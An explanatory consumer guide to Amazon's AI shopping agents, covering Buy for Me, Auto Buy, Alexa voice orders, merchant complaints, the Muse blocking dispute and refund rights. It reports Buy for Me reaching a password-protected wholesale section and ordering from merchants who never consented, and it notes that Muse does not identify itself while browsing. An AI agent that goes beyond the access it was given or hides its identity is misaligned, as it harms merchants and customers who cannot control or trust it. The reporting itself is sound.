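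Suppose the backpack costs $68, with $7 for shipping and $5 in tax, for an estimate of $80. If the AI finds a total of $89 at the brand's checkout, it completes the order. At $91, it stops, and the customer gets a second request for approval. An extra $9 is a modest increase on the backpack, but the same rule allows a charge of $22 on a $12 order of stickers, 83% more than the customer saw. Some orders are that small. One shop owner told a newspaper that her Buy for Me orders were for things like a single eraser or pen.

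Neither Amazon's March post nor Schock's summary mentions the $10 allowance, so Amazon may have changed or dropped it. Users can check for it in the wording next to the estimated total. They can also compare the estimate with the shop's confirmation email to see any difference.

Two other limits from 2025 can make Buy for Me more expensive than using the link. Each order could contain only one item, so a customer buying three notebooks from a shop with flat $6 shipping would pay $18 in shipping through Buy for Me and $6 through the link. The AI also couldn't enter discount codes. If the backpack brand gives new customers 10% off, the customer saves $6.80 by entering the code on the brand's own site. Buy for Me makes most sense for a single full-price item from a shop where the customer has no account.

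### Who answers for the order

The Buy for Me terms, which EcommerceBytes quotes, make Amazon the customer's agent and the brand the seller. Amazon never owns or possesses the goods. The brand handles shipping, returns, exchanges and questions, even though the customer found the product, approved the order and can track it in Amazon's app.

Amazon's returns policy and purchase guarantee don't apply to these orders. The guarantee covers only items that a third-party seller both sells and ships, according to Amazon's *A-to-z Guarantee*. A customer may have 60 days to return the backpack, or 14, or may only be able to exchange it, depending on the brand's policy. That policy is on the brand's website, so it is worth opening the Shop Direct link to read it before tapping Buy for Me.

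Published descriptions of Buy for Me don't mention a 24-hour cancellation window like Auto Buy's, so a customer who wants to cancel presumably has to contact the shop before it packs the order.

### Where the product details come from

Shop Direct listings copy their descriptions, images, prices and ratings from the shops' own websites, according to Amazon's FAQ, as reported in Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026). Amazon refreshes these details regularly and "may modify these for display". In most cases before March 2026, Amazon seems to have gathered them by scraping, which means using software to extract information from web pages.

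A scraped listing is accurate only as of when Amazon copied it. If the backpack brand raises its price from $68 to $75 at noon and Amazon doesn't read the page again until the next morning, Amazon's listing will show the old price for the rest of the day. An order placed that evening would come to a little over $87 with tax. That is within the $10 allowance, so the order would go through at the higher price without the user being asked again.

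Amazon tries to catch such errors by using AI to check that prices and descriptions are right and that items are in stock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers after listing their products* (2026). EcomCrew reports that the price and stock checks happen before a listing goes live. Checks made then can't catch an item that sells out later.

The shop's own checkout should be a second check on what the AI can buy, but it has failed. Sammy Gorin, a New York artist, keeps her wholesale prices in a password-protected part of her website, where only approved retailers can buy. She told Modern Retail that she had still been able to buy a product from that section through Buy for Me. Amazon's system evidently reached something that ordinary visitors couldn't. Perhaps it can also reach products that a shop has hidden from its menus but not deleted, which would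 explain how customers could order discontinued items. Amazon hasn't published an explanation.

### The complaints of December 2025 and January 2026

Angie Chua founded Bobo Design Studio, a stationery brand in Palm Springs, California, in 2016 and had always avoided selling on Amazon. In late December 2025 she noticed odd orders from email addresses ending in buyforme.amazon. She explained in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Twin Cities small business owners say Amazon’s AI lists their products* (2026) that she first suspected fraud, because criminals often test a stolen card with one small purchase. Then a friend told her about Amazon's new programs, and she found most or all of her catalog on Amazon.

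Several of the orders were for products that were out of stock or that she had removed from her shop. She canceled and refunded them. Amazon's listing for one of her vinyl stickers had a photograph of pants, which she has never sold. Amazon says it doesn't use AI to generate images of brands' products, so the picture probably came from elsewhere on the web, though nobody has traced it.

Chua's video about this, posted on 28 December, received nearly 16,000 likes and led other owners to search for their own shops. Amanda Stewart of Mochi Kids, a children's clothing business in Salt Lake City, found 4,000 of her products on Amazon. She had received around 16 Buy for Me orders since November and had shipped some before she realized where they came from. After that she canceled all of them.

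SiliconANGLE reports that Hitchcock Paper, a stationery supplier in Virginia, learned of the program when it received dozens of orders for a stress ball it doesn't sell. Buyers noticed errors too. In Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), the stationery seller Sarah Burzio recalls that she didn't mind the mysterious orders around Christmas at first, because they brought in customers, but then people started complaining.

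Emily Johnson, a goldsmith in Minneapolis, found that Amazon had described one of her silver rings as gold. She had her products removed before anyone ordered the ring. Two other business owners found their gift cards listed on Amazon.

It is hard to tell how common such errors were, because Amazon has published no figure for canceled or mistaken orders. Chua's survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, and she told SiliconANGLE that more than 180 businesses had contacted her. Most of these people had heard about the problem from her, and their reports concern consent rather than accuracy, so a shop whose listing had no errors could have answered the survey. Customers could buy more than 500,000 products through Buy for Me at the time, so the handful of documented mistakes could reflect an error rate well below 1%, or a much higher one that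 few people reported.

Shop owners mainly complained that nobody had asked them, but buyers have more reason to worry about the faults in the listings.

| Fault | What it can mean for the buyer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinued or sold-out item | An order that the shop cancels days later, perhaps too late for a birthday | The product's page on the shop's own site |
| Wrong photograph | A sticker in the post instead of a pair of pants | Whether the title, text and picture agree |
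| Wrong material in the description | A silver ring at a price the buyer thought was for gold | The shop's own description |
| Item the shop doesn't sell | No delivery, or something else in its place | A search on the shop's site |
| Wholesale price on a retail listing | A bargain that the shop may refuse to honor | Whether the shop's public price is much higher |
| Shop that never agreed to take part | A canceled order, even with a correct listing | The shop's email, before relying on delivery |

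The silver ring would have been the worst of these for a customer because it might have arrived without any sign of trouble. If someone had bought it through Buy for Me as a gold ring, Johnson would have shipped the silver ring that she describes correctly on her own website. Under the terms, she is the seller and has to deal with the complaint, even though Amazon made the error. A reasonable jeweler would probably take the ring back but might object to paying the return postage. De Liu, who teaches information and decision sciences at the University of Minnesota, told the Star Tribune that merchants in the program "become a warehouse" and that mistakes by the AI put retailers in an awkward position.

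Nearly every check in the table involves opening the shop's website, so a customer who does them is already partway to buying there. For jewelry, gifts with a deadline, or anything expensive, it is usually better to buy directly from the shop's site.

### Amazon's reply and the product feeds

In January 2026, Amazon answered the complaints by describing both programs as tests that help customers find products and bring businesses extra sales. It said feedback had been positive and that it would promptly remove any business that opted out by email. Amazon takes no commission on Buy for Me orders. EcommerceBytes reports that Amazon had promised from the start not to use data from these transactions to decide what to stock or how to price its own goods.

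The opt-out only partly worked. SiliconANGLE reports that Amazon took down Chua's listings within a few days, but she told Modern Retail that incomplete "shell" listings remained, with jumbled titles made from her keywords. Customers may want to avoid buying from such listings.

Amazon wrote in April 2025 that brands "have the choice if they want to participate". The shops in these reports could make that choice only after Amazon had listed them, and only if they noticed. The analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas called the approach "very unlike Amazon". Amazon normally has brands apply or set up listings themselves.

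On 11 March 2026 Amazon began accepting product feeds for Shop Direct from three specialist companies, Feedonomics, Salsify and CEDCommerce. A feed is a file or data connection through which a shop sends out its current catalog, prices and stock. Many shops already use companies like these to supply feeds to other sales channels. If the backpack brand uses a feed and raises its price at noon, Amazon should have the new price almost at once. For shops that take part, this removes the main cause of stale listings.

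PPC Land presented the feeds as basing the program on merchants' consent. Shops that sign up do consent, but most of the catalog at that point had probably been listed without it. Buy for Me covered 65,000 products at launch and just over half a million in November 2025, according to Amazon. By the day the feeds opened, it covered "tens of millions", and Shop Direct as a whole had over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants. Few of those can have come through feeds that Amazon had only just begun to accept. Amazon also didn't say that it would remove the shops it had listed without asking.

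The next step was a portal for merchants, which Schock reported at the start of November 2026. A shop creates an account, proves that it owns its website and connects its catalog, directly or through a feed company. It can then see which of its products are visible to Amazon's customers. Participation is free, and the shop can leave at any time. EMARKETER's *Amazon makes it easier for brands to drive sales* noted in March that Amazon wouldn't discuss how it might eventually make money from the program.

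A Shop Direct listing may show either live data from a shop that joined or a copy of a web page from a shop that may not know it is listed. Amazon's descriptions don't mention a label that tells customers which kind they are seeing. It is safest to assume that any listing might be out of date, particularly one from a very small shop.

### Amazon's rules for other companies' agents

Amazon was trying to keep other companies' AI out of its store while its own AI was buying from other retailers. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser, Comet, lets users ask an agent to find and buy things on Amazon. A federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, two days before the Shop Direct feeds opened.

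Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store from the agent, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who sent Muse to Amazon got a popup about "an unauthorized AI agent" that violated the Conditions of Use. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading a federal appeals court.

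Both moves rest on contract law. Websites usually turn away automated visitors with a file called robots.txt, which lists by name the programs that should keep out, but Muse gave no name that Amazon could list. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon could also no longer use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Amazon therefore had to rely on the conditions that every customer accepts.

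Amazon says that applications that buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Its spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which have to deal with the restaurants whose meals they sell. Chua could have made the same argument about Buy for Me.

The two situations still arguably differ. Amazon removes a shop that asks to leave, whereas Meta refused the same request. Buy for Me orders carry an address that includes Amazon's name, but Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. The most serious difference is security. An agent that signs in to a customer's Amazon account could reach years of orders, saved addresses and stored cards. Buy for Me orders without using any account the customer has at the shop, and Amazon says it cannot see the customer's other orders from that brand. If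 Muse mishandled a password, Amazon's customers would be harmed, and many would blame Amazon.

Meta argues that the customer owns the account and has asked for help with it. It says Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because these details are kept in secure storage and the agent can use them without reading them. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store credentials. Both statements could be accurate, since Muse could store a password where the AI can't read it.

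Amazon also has a commercial reason to block outside agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) points to its advertising business, which brought in $68 billion last year, around a tenth of its revenue. An agent that goes straight to the product its user asked for has little need for sponsored results. Amazon has complained that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages. Some customers would miss suggestions based on their history, but others would gladly skip them. Jassy denies that outside agents caused the recent slowdown in Amazon's advertising growth.

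Amazon's security objection is sound whatever its motives, and would justify requiring agents to identify themselves and to sign in more safely than with a stored password. Its argument about permission is much weaker. Amazon faults Meta for never telling it that Muse would enter its store, but Amazon didn't tell Stewart that it had listed 4,000 of her products. Amazon can also detect an unwanted agent, block it and go to court, whereas Hitchcock Paper had to work out what was happening from orders for a stress ball. The merchant portal brings Amazon closer to the standard it sets for others, and Amazon would meet that standard if it listed only shops that had signed up.

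For now, customers who rely on Muse have to complete their Amazon purchases themselves or use Alexa for Shopping, though this may change. Constantin reports that Jassy told analysts in October that few people shop through outside agents yet because the experience is "still not great", but that Amazon expects to work with some of them. According to Meta, shopping is already the most common use of Muse.

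## Getting money back after an unwanted purchase

An unwanted order gets harder to undo the longer a customer waits. On the first day, a tap in the app is usually enough. Two months later, the customer may have to persuade a bank or an arbitrator that something was wrong with the order, and having changed their mind won't be a sufficient reason.

### The steps in order

1. Cancel the order in Your Orders. Auto Buy promises 24 hours for this, but it is worth trying later if the item hasn't shipped.
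2. Return the item. Customers can send most items back within 30 days, according to Amazon, which handles the return itself if it shipped the item.
3. Claim under the A-to-z Guarantee, Amazon's refund scheme for goods that an independent seller both sells and ships.
4. Dispute the charge with the card issuer.
5. Go to small claims court or, after a 60-day negotiation stage, to arbitration.

| Step | Auto Buy order noticed on day three | Voice order by a child | Wrong item through Buy for Me |
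|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Only if the item hasn't shipped | Yes, until it ships | Too late once the item has come |
| Return | The best route | The best route for physical goods | Depends on the shop, which refuses |
| A-to-z Guarantee | No, because Amazon shipped the item | Only if an independent seller shipped it | Almost certainly not |
| Card dispute | Weak | Arguable | Strong if the item differs from the shop's own confirmation |
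| Small claims or arbitration | Weak if Amazon followed the request | Possible, against Amazon | Possible, against the shop or Amazon |

A customer who asks the card issuer for a refund can no longer get one under the guarantee, so a guarantee claim has to come before a card dispute. Amazon's terms also require the customer to try to resolve the problem with the seller first. If an item is faulty or not as described, the customer requests a return and gives the seller 48 hours to authorize it. If a parcel is missing, the customer contacts the seller, waits 48 hours, and can claim once the parcel is three days late or the tracking wrongly shows it as delivered.

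The refund for a faulty or wrong item includes shipping in both directions. A buyer who changes their mind usually gets back only the item's price, and the seller may deduct a restocking fee. Amazon's help menu has a page for appealing a denied claim.

Customers can file a guarantee claim up to 90 days after the last possible delivery date, but US law gives credit card holders only 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to dispute a billing error. If a parcel was due by 1 December 2026 and the card statement went out on 5 December, the guarantee runs until 1 March, but the right to dispute the charge ends on 3 February. A customer who files a guarantee claim in mid-February and loses is too late for a statutory card dispute, so it makes sense to file the guarantee claim by early January.

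### What counts as an unauthorized card charge

Under the Truth in Lending Act, the main US law on credit cards, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized charges. A charge is unauthorized if someone else made it without authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Authority can be actual, implied or "apparent", meaning the cardholder's behavior gave the seller good reason to believe the person was allowed to use the card.

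An Auto Buy order probably doesn't meet this definition. The customer chose the item, set the price and ticked the box, so either the customer made the purchase or Amazon made it with the customer's actual authority. Forgetting about the request doesn't withdraw it. The answer could be different if Amazon paid more than the target price, bought another product, or acted on a request the customer had already deleted, because Amazon would then have exceeded its instructions. The best evidence of those instructions would be a screenshot of the review screen, taken when the customer set up the request.

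The same law separately covers billing errors, which include goods that never arrive and goods that differ from what the customer ordered. Poor quality in goods the customer has accepted doesn't count as a billing error. The customer must send the card issuer a written notice, and the issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

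Debit cards come under another law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The Act defines an unauthorized transfer by actual authority alone, which can help the cardholder, but it gives no comparable right to dispute wrong goods. Card network rules often allow such a dispute, but the money has already left the account, so the customer is asking for it back rather than withholding payment.

### An Auto Buy order noticed on day three

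Suppose Amazon buys a $149 pair of headphones for a customer on a Friday evening, and the customer then receives the same pair as a present. The 24-hour window ends on Saturday, but the customer doesn't learn of the order until Monday, when the parcel is on the doorstep.

The customer can start a return from Your Orders, preferably with the box unopened. Auto Buy is reportedly limited to items that Amazon ships, so the customer deals with Amazon rather than the seller. The A-to-z Guarantee does not help, since its terms refer customers with Prime-delivered marketplace items to Amazon's customer service. Under the Conditions of Use, Amazon takes ownership of a returned item only when it reaches the warehouse, so the customer should keep the tracking receipt until the refund arrives.

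Amazon accepts returns of most items, but not all. If an item can't be returned, cancelling within 24 hours may be the only easy way to get the money back, and the customer should know this before ticking the Auto Buy box. The product page usually gives the return terms. An order that Amazon places on Black Friday may have a longer return period than usual, because the guarantee terms mention an extension for Christmas orders.

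A card dispute over the headphones would probably fail, since Amazon could show the record of the ticked box. It could also put the customer's account at risk, because the Conditions of Use let Amazon close accounts at its sole discretion. A customer with years of Kindle books could lose more than $149. If the return period has also passed, and Amazon bought the right item at the right price, the customer has little basis left for seeking a refund.

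### When an order placed by software binds the customer

A customer might object that nobody approved the headphones on the day of purchase. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, addresses that objection. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. Washington's version, adopted in 2020, matters most here because Washington law governs most disputes under Amazon's terms.

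The Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2023) defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates an action or responds to one without a person reviewing it. Section 14 of the model text then gives two ways to make a contract with such programs:

- Two electronic agents can make a contract with each other, even if no human being knew what they were doing or looked at the terms.
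- A person can make a contract with an electronic agent by doing something the person is free to refuse, if the person knows or has reason to know that this will cause the program to complete the transaction.

Ticking the Auto Buy box fits the second description fairly well, because the customer could have left it empty and had good reason to know what it did. However, the button underneath is labelled "Create price alert", so someone who ticked the box by accident could reasonably argue that the button gave no reason to expect a purchase. A court would probably ask what else the screen showed.

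The delay doesn't help the customer much either. The owner of an office computer that reorders paper whenever stock runs low is liable for the paper, and Auto Buy follows the same kind of fixed rule. A law written in 1999 is harder to apply to an assistant that picks "healthy snacks" by its own criteria, but with Scheduled Actions, the customer completes that purchase at checkout.

Section 10 lets an individual who makes an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent undo the result if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. After learning of the error, the individual must promptly tell the other party and take reasonable steps to return the goods. The right doesn't apply if the individual has used the goods or benefited from them. Companies can't remove this right in their terms.

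Whether Section 10 applies depends mostly on how the system confirms a request. Suppose a customer types a target price of $1,500 for the headphones instead of $150, and Amazon buys them the same day at $170. Section 10 almost certainly doesn't help, because Amazon showed the wrong figure on the review screen and then gave the customer 24 hours to cancel. Suppose instead that a customer tells the assistant to change a delivery to "every month", meaning every three months, and the change takes effect at once with no summary. If extra boxes arrive, the customer has a reasonable case for returning them unopened.

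Section 10(2) covers the person's error but, oddly, gives no clear right to a customer who did nothing wrong when the program makes the error. If the customer says "three months" and the assistant registers "one month", the ordinary law of mistake and the terms of the contract apply instead. The customer should still have a good argument there, since nobody agreed to monthly deliveries.

### A voice order placed by a child

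If a six-year-old orders a $160 dollhouse through an Echo that has voice purchasing on and no code, a parent who sees the notification in time can cancel the order. Otherwise the parent can return the dollhouse without having to prove who spoke. Canceling or returning the item resolves the problem for nearly every family. Digital purchases are harder to refund because the A-to-z Guarantee excludes them. Under the Alexa Terms of Use, Amazon's sales of extras such as additional game levels are also final unless its returns policy provides otherwise.

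If Amazon refuses a refund, its terms favor the company. Customers accept the Conditions of Use on behalf of their household and anyone else who uses the account, and they take responsibility for everything done under it. The Alexa terms, last updated in May 2026, add that Alexa may get things wrong by "taking an action different from what you requested", and limit Amazon's total liability for any claim about Alexa to $50 unless the law requires more. That cap applies to damages and shouldn't affect an ordinary refund, so a parent who returns the dollhouse in time should still get $160 back.

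These clauses don't settle the question for the card issuer. The child had no actual authority to spend the money, but Amazon would argue that the parent gave apparent authority by leaving voice purchasing on. That argument is stronger if the parent has let the child's earlier orders go through without complaint. The parent also has to show that the family got no benefit from the purchase. This is difficult once the dollhouse has been unpacked and set up, so it's better to leave it in its box until the dispute is over.

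Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic order belongs to a person "if it was the act of the person", and a security procedure can serve as evidence of that. A four-digit voice code makes an unwanted order much less likely, but if one goes through with the correct code, the parent will find it harder to deny. Without a code, the household can say that anyone might have placed the order. In most states children can also back out of contracts they make themselves, though Amazon would reply that its contract is with the parent.

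Parents have a better argument for a refund if the order came through a kid skill, because Amazon requires a parent's approval for purchases there unless someone has changed the default setting. The transcript in the Alexa app should show which skill was running.

Amazon has lost a case about children's purchases before. In November 2011 it began allowing purchases inside apps, at first without a password, and children playing games ran up charges of up to $99.99 at a time. One mother complained of $358.42 in charges. In March 2012 Amazon began requiring a password for single charges above $20, but children could still make any number of smaller purchases without one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued in July 2014. On 26 April 2016, a federal judge in Seattle ruled that Amazon had billed parents unfairly because it had not obtained their informed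 consent. The case ended in April 2017 with more than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds.

Amazon had pointed out that it refunded parents who complained. The judge wasn't persuaded, because many parents didn't know about the charges or that they could get the money back. The same reasoning would apply to a voice order that nobody in the house noticed. It is weaker for Auto Buy, where an adult has ticked a box for one product at one price, but it suggests that a right to cancel an order can't replace getting consent first.

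### A Buy for Me order where the wrong item came

A customer pays $80 for a large black backpack through Buy for Me but receives a small blue one. The shop handles returns for these orders, and it refuses a refund.

The A-to-z Guarantee probably doesn't cover the backpack. Amazon's *Standing behind every purchase, every time* describes the guarantee as covering products "purchased in our store", and a Buy for Me purchase takes place in the other shop's store. The backpack shop is a third party that sold and shipped the item itself, but Amazon uses "third-party seller" for sellers in its own store. The guarantee's terms don't mention Buy for Me, so this is an interpretation of the wording. The customer loses little by asking Amazon, as long as they don't miss the card deadline.

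Amazon has a second guarantee for purchases on other companies' websites, but it covers only payments made through Amazon Pay. Buy for Me normally enters the customer's card details in the shop's checkout, which does not count as paying through Amazon Pay. The customer can check by logging in to Amazon Pay and looking for the transaction. If it is there, the customer must wait 15 days from the order date and then has 75 days to file a claim, according to Amazon's *A-to-z Guarantee Protection for Buyers*. A customer who receives the wrong item must also contact the seller within 14 days of getting it.

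That leaves a card dispute as the best route, and its chances depend on who made the mistake. The customer can find out by comparing the backpack with the shop's confirmation email. If the email describes a large black backpack, the shop sent the wrong goods, which counts as a billing error. If it describes a small blue one, the shop sent what Amazon's AI ordered and may well win the dispute by showing the card issuer a matching order and packing slip.

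In that second situation, the customer's dispute is with Amazon. Amazon's software, acting as the customer's agent, made a contract with the shop's software, and under section 14 no person had to review it. The customer can still argue that an agent who buys the wrong thing is responsible for the mistake. Amazon can respond with its disclaimer about Alexa's mistakes, its $50 limit and a clause refusing responsibility for other businesses' products, but none of these was clearly written for an AI that fills in a checkout incorrectly. Screenshots of Amazon's listing and of the page where the customer confirmed the order would show what Amazon was supposed to buy.

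Merchants' complaints suggest that some customers dispute these orders. Morton's *Amazon's "Buy For Me" Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* quotes a seller on Reddit who reported chargebacks, meaning payments reversed by the card issuer, on 28% of Buy for Me orders. The seller had received only "a dozen or so" orders, so that is three or four customers, too few to support a general rate. Another seller had eight orders in a month, and half of those customers called to ask where their parcels were, apparently because shipping notices weren't reaching them through the email address that Amazon generates. One wanted a return label, which the seller couldn't email to him for the same reason. If a shop seems to be ignoring messages, it's therefore worth calling before assuming that it has refused.

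### Small claims and arbitration since August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Amazon changed its Conditions of Use so that nearly all disputes with US customers go to individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. The new terms also bar customers from suing together in a class action. Under the old terms, customers had to sue in the courts of King County, Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters.

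According to PPC Land (2026), a customer has to contact customer service, then send Amazon a Notice of Dispute on its claim form and negotiate in good faith for 60 days before filing for arbitration with JAMS, a private arbitration company. The hearing takes place by video, in the customer's home county or somewhere both sides accept. Amazon says it will pay most of the cost.

A customer who waits out the 60 days before arbitration can easily miss the deadline for a card dispute. In the earlier example, a customer who sends the notice on 15 December can't start arbitration before 13 February, ten days after the right to dispute the charge has expired. The customer can pursue both at the same time, and nothing in the published accounts of the clause requires waiting before writing to the card issuer.

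Customers can still sue in small claims court, and the 60-day stage appears to apply only to arbitration. Small claims courts handle claims of up to a few thousand dollars, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s New User Agreement Seeks to Curb Class-Action Suits* (2026). That is enough for almost anything a shopping assistant might buy. Procedures are simple, and most people go without a lawyer. For a $160 dollhouse or a backpack that Amazon's AI ordered wrongly, small claims court is probably a better choice than arbitration. The arbitration agreement is between the customer and Amazon, so it doesn't obviously protect the shop that sold the backpack, though the shop may have its own arbitration clause and may be in another state.

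The waiver matters most for losses too small for anyone to pursue alone, as TechSpot also notes. Suppose Buy for Me charged 100,000 customers $9 more than the estimate, within the $10 allowance reported in 2025, and a lawyer thought the allowance was unlawful. Their combined loss of $900,000 would be enough to justify a lawsuit, but each customer would have to fill in a form, negotiate for 60 days and argue a separate case over $9. Even if one of them won, the decision wouldn't count as a precedent for the others.

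About 75,000 people who said Alexa had recorded them without consent got around an earlier clause of this kind by filing separate claims. Morton (2026), in *Amazon Reinstates Arbitration, Class Action Waiver After Costly Mass Claims*, reports that the filing fees came to tens of millions of dollars. Amazon dropped arbitration in May 2021. The new clause makes mass claims much cheaper for Amazon to resist. If coordinated lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within six months, JAMS groups them into batches, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. When there are more than 2,500 claims, each batch contains at least 500, so 75,000 claims would produce at most 150 sets of fees.

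Amazon told customers by email on the day the change took effect. Anyone who keeps using an Amazon service accepts the change, and customers cannot opt out while keeping their accounts. Lawsuits pending on 14 August can continue, but the arbitration clause covers new claims about older purchases. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Reinstates Binding Arbitration, Bars Class-Action Lawsuits* (2026), called arbitration "a fast, cost-effective way to resolve disputes".

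That may be true for one customer with a few thousand dollars at stake, since a video hearing is easier than a trip to Seattle. It is less helpful when many people each lose a small amount. Lawyers can still file a class action and ask a judge to reject the waiver, but courts have generally enforced such terms.

### The Prime settlement and the role of regulators

The clause binds customers but not the government, so the FTC can still sue over a practice that costs each person a few dollars. In its largest case against Amazon, filed in June 2023, the FTC accused the company of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. On 17 September 2025, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. Eight days later, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement included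 a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people, with automatic payments of up to $51 each.

The FTC's Prime case concerned screens and buttons, including a checkout where the option to decline Prime was hard to find. The settlement required a clear button for declining. The law behind the case covers subscriptions and other arrangements in which a company treats silence as agreement, so it fits Subscribe & Save better than Auto Buy, where the customer gives an instruction. But a button labeled "Create price alert" that authorizes a purchase raises the same question of whether people knew what they were agreeing to. The FTC has not brought a case over that button. Regulators are also slow, with the Prime refunds covering sign-ups going back to 2019, so anyone who wants $149 back this month has to use the ordinary steps.

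### Dash buttons and the stricter rule in Europe

European law is stricter about purchases at a price the customer hasn't seen. Amazon's Dash button was a small wireless device that ordered one particular product when someone pressed it. The price could change between presses, and Amazon's terms let it send a substitute. A German consumer association sued, and on 10 January 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Munich ruled against Amazon. The court objected that customers didn't get the price and product details immediately before ordering, and that the button had no label saying that pressing it created an obligation to pay. Amazon stopped selling the buttons worldwide within about two months.

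The ruling applied German rules that come from the EU's Consumer Rights Directive. Under these rules, an online shop must show the total price directly before the customer orders, and the order button must make it unmistakable that the customer will have to pay. If the button doesn't do this, the customer isn't bound by the order.

Auto Buy shows a maximum price, which the Dash button didn't. The customer still doesn't see the actual total, though Amazon could argue that someone who agrees to pay up to €150 knows enough. "Create price alert" would be a poor label under this rule. In May 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the button must state the duty to pay even if that duty depends on a later event. The case involved a German company that pursued tenants' claims against landlords and took a fee only under certain conditions. A price falling to its target looks like such an event,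 so Amazon probably couldn't defend the label by arguing that payment is conditional.

Amazon could comply by sending customers the current price and asking them to tap once more. EU customers also have 14 days after delivery to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. Noticing an unwanted pair of headphones three days after delivery would be a minor nuisance for them, because they would have a legal right to a refund whatever the shop's own returns policy.
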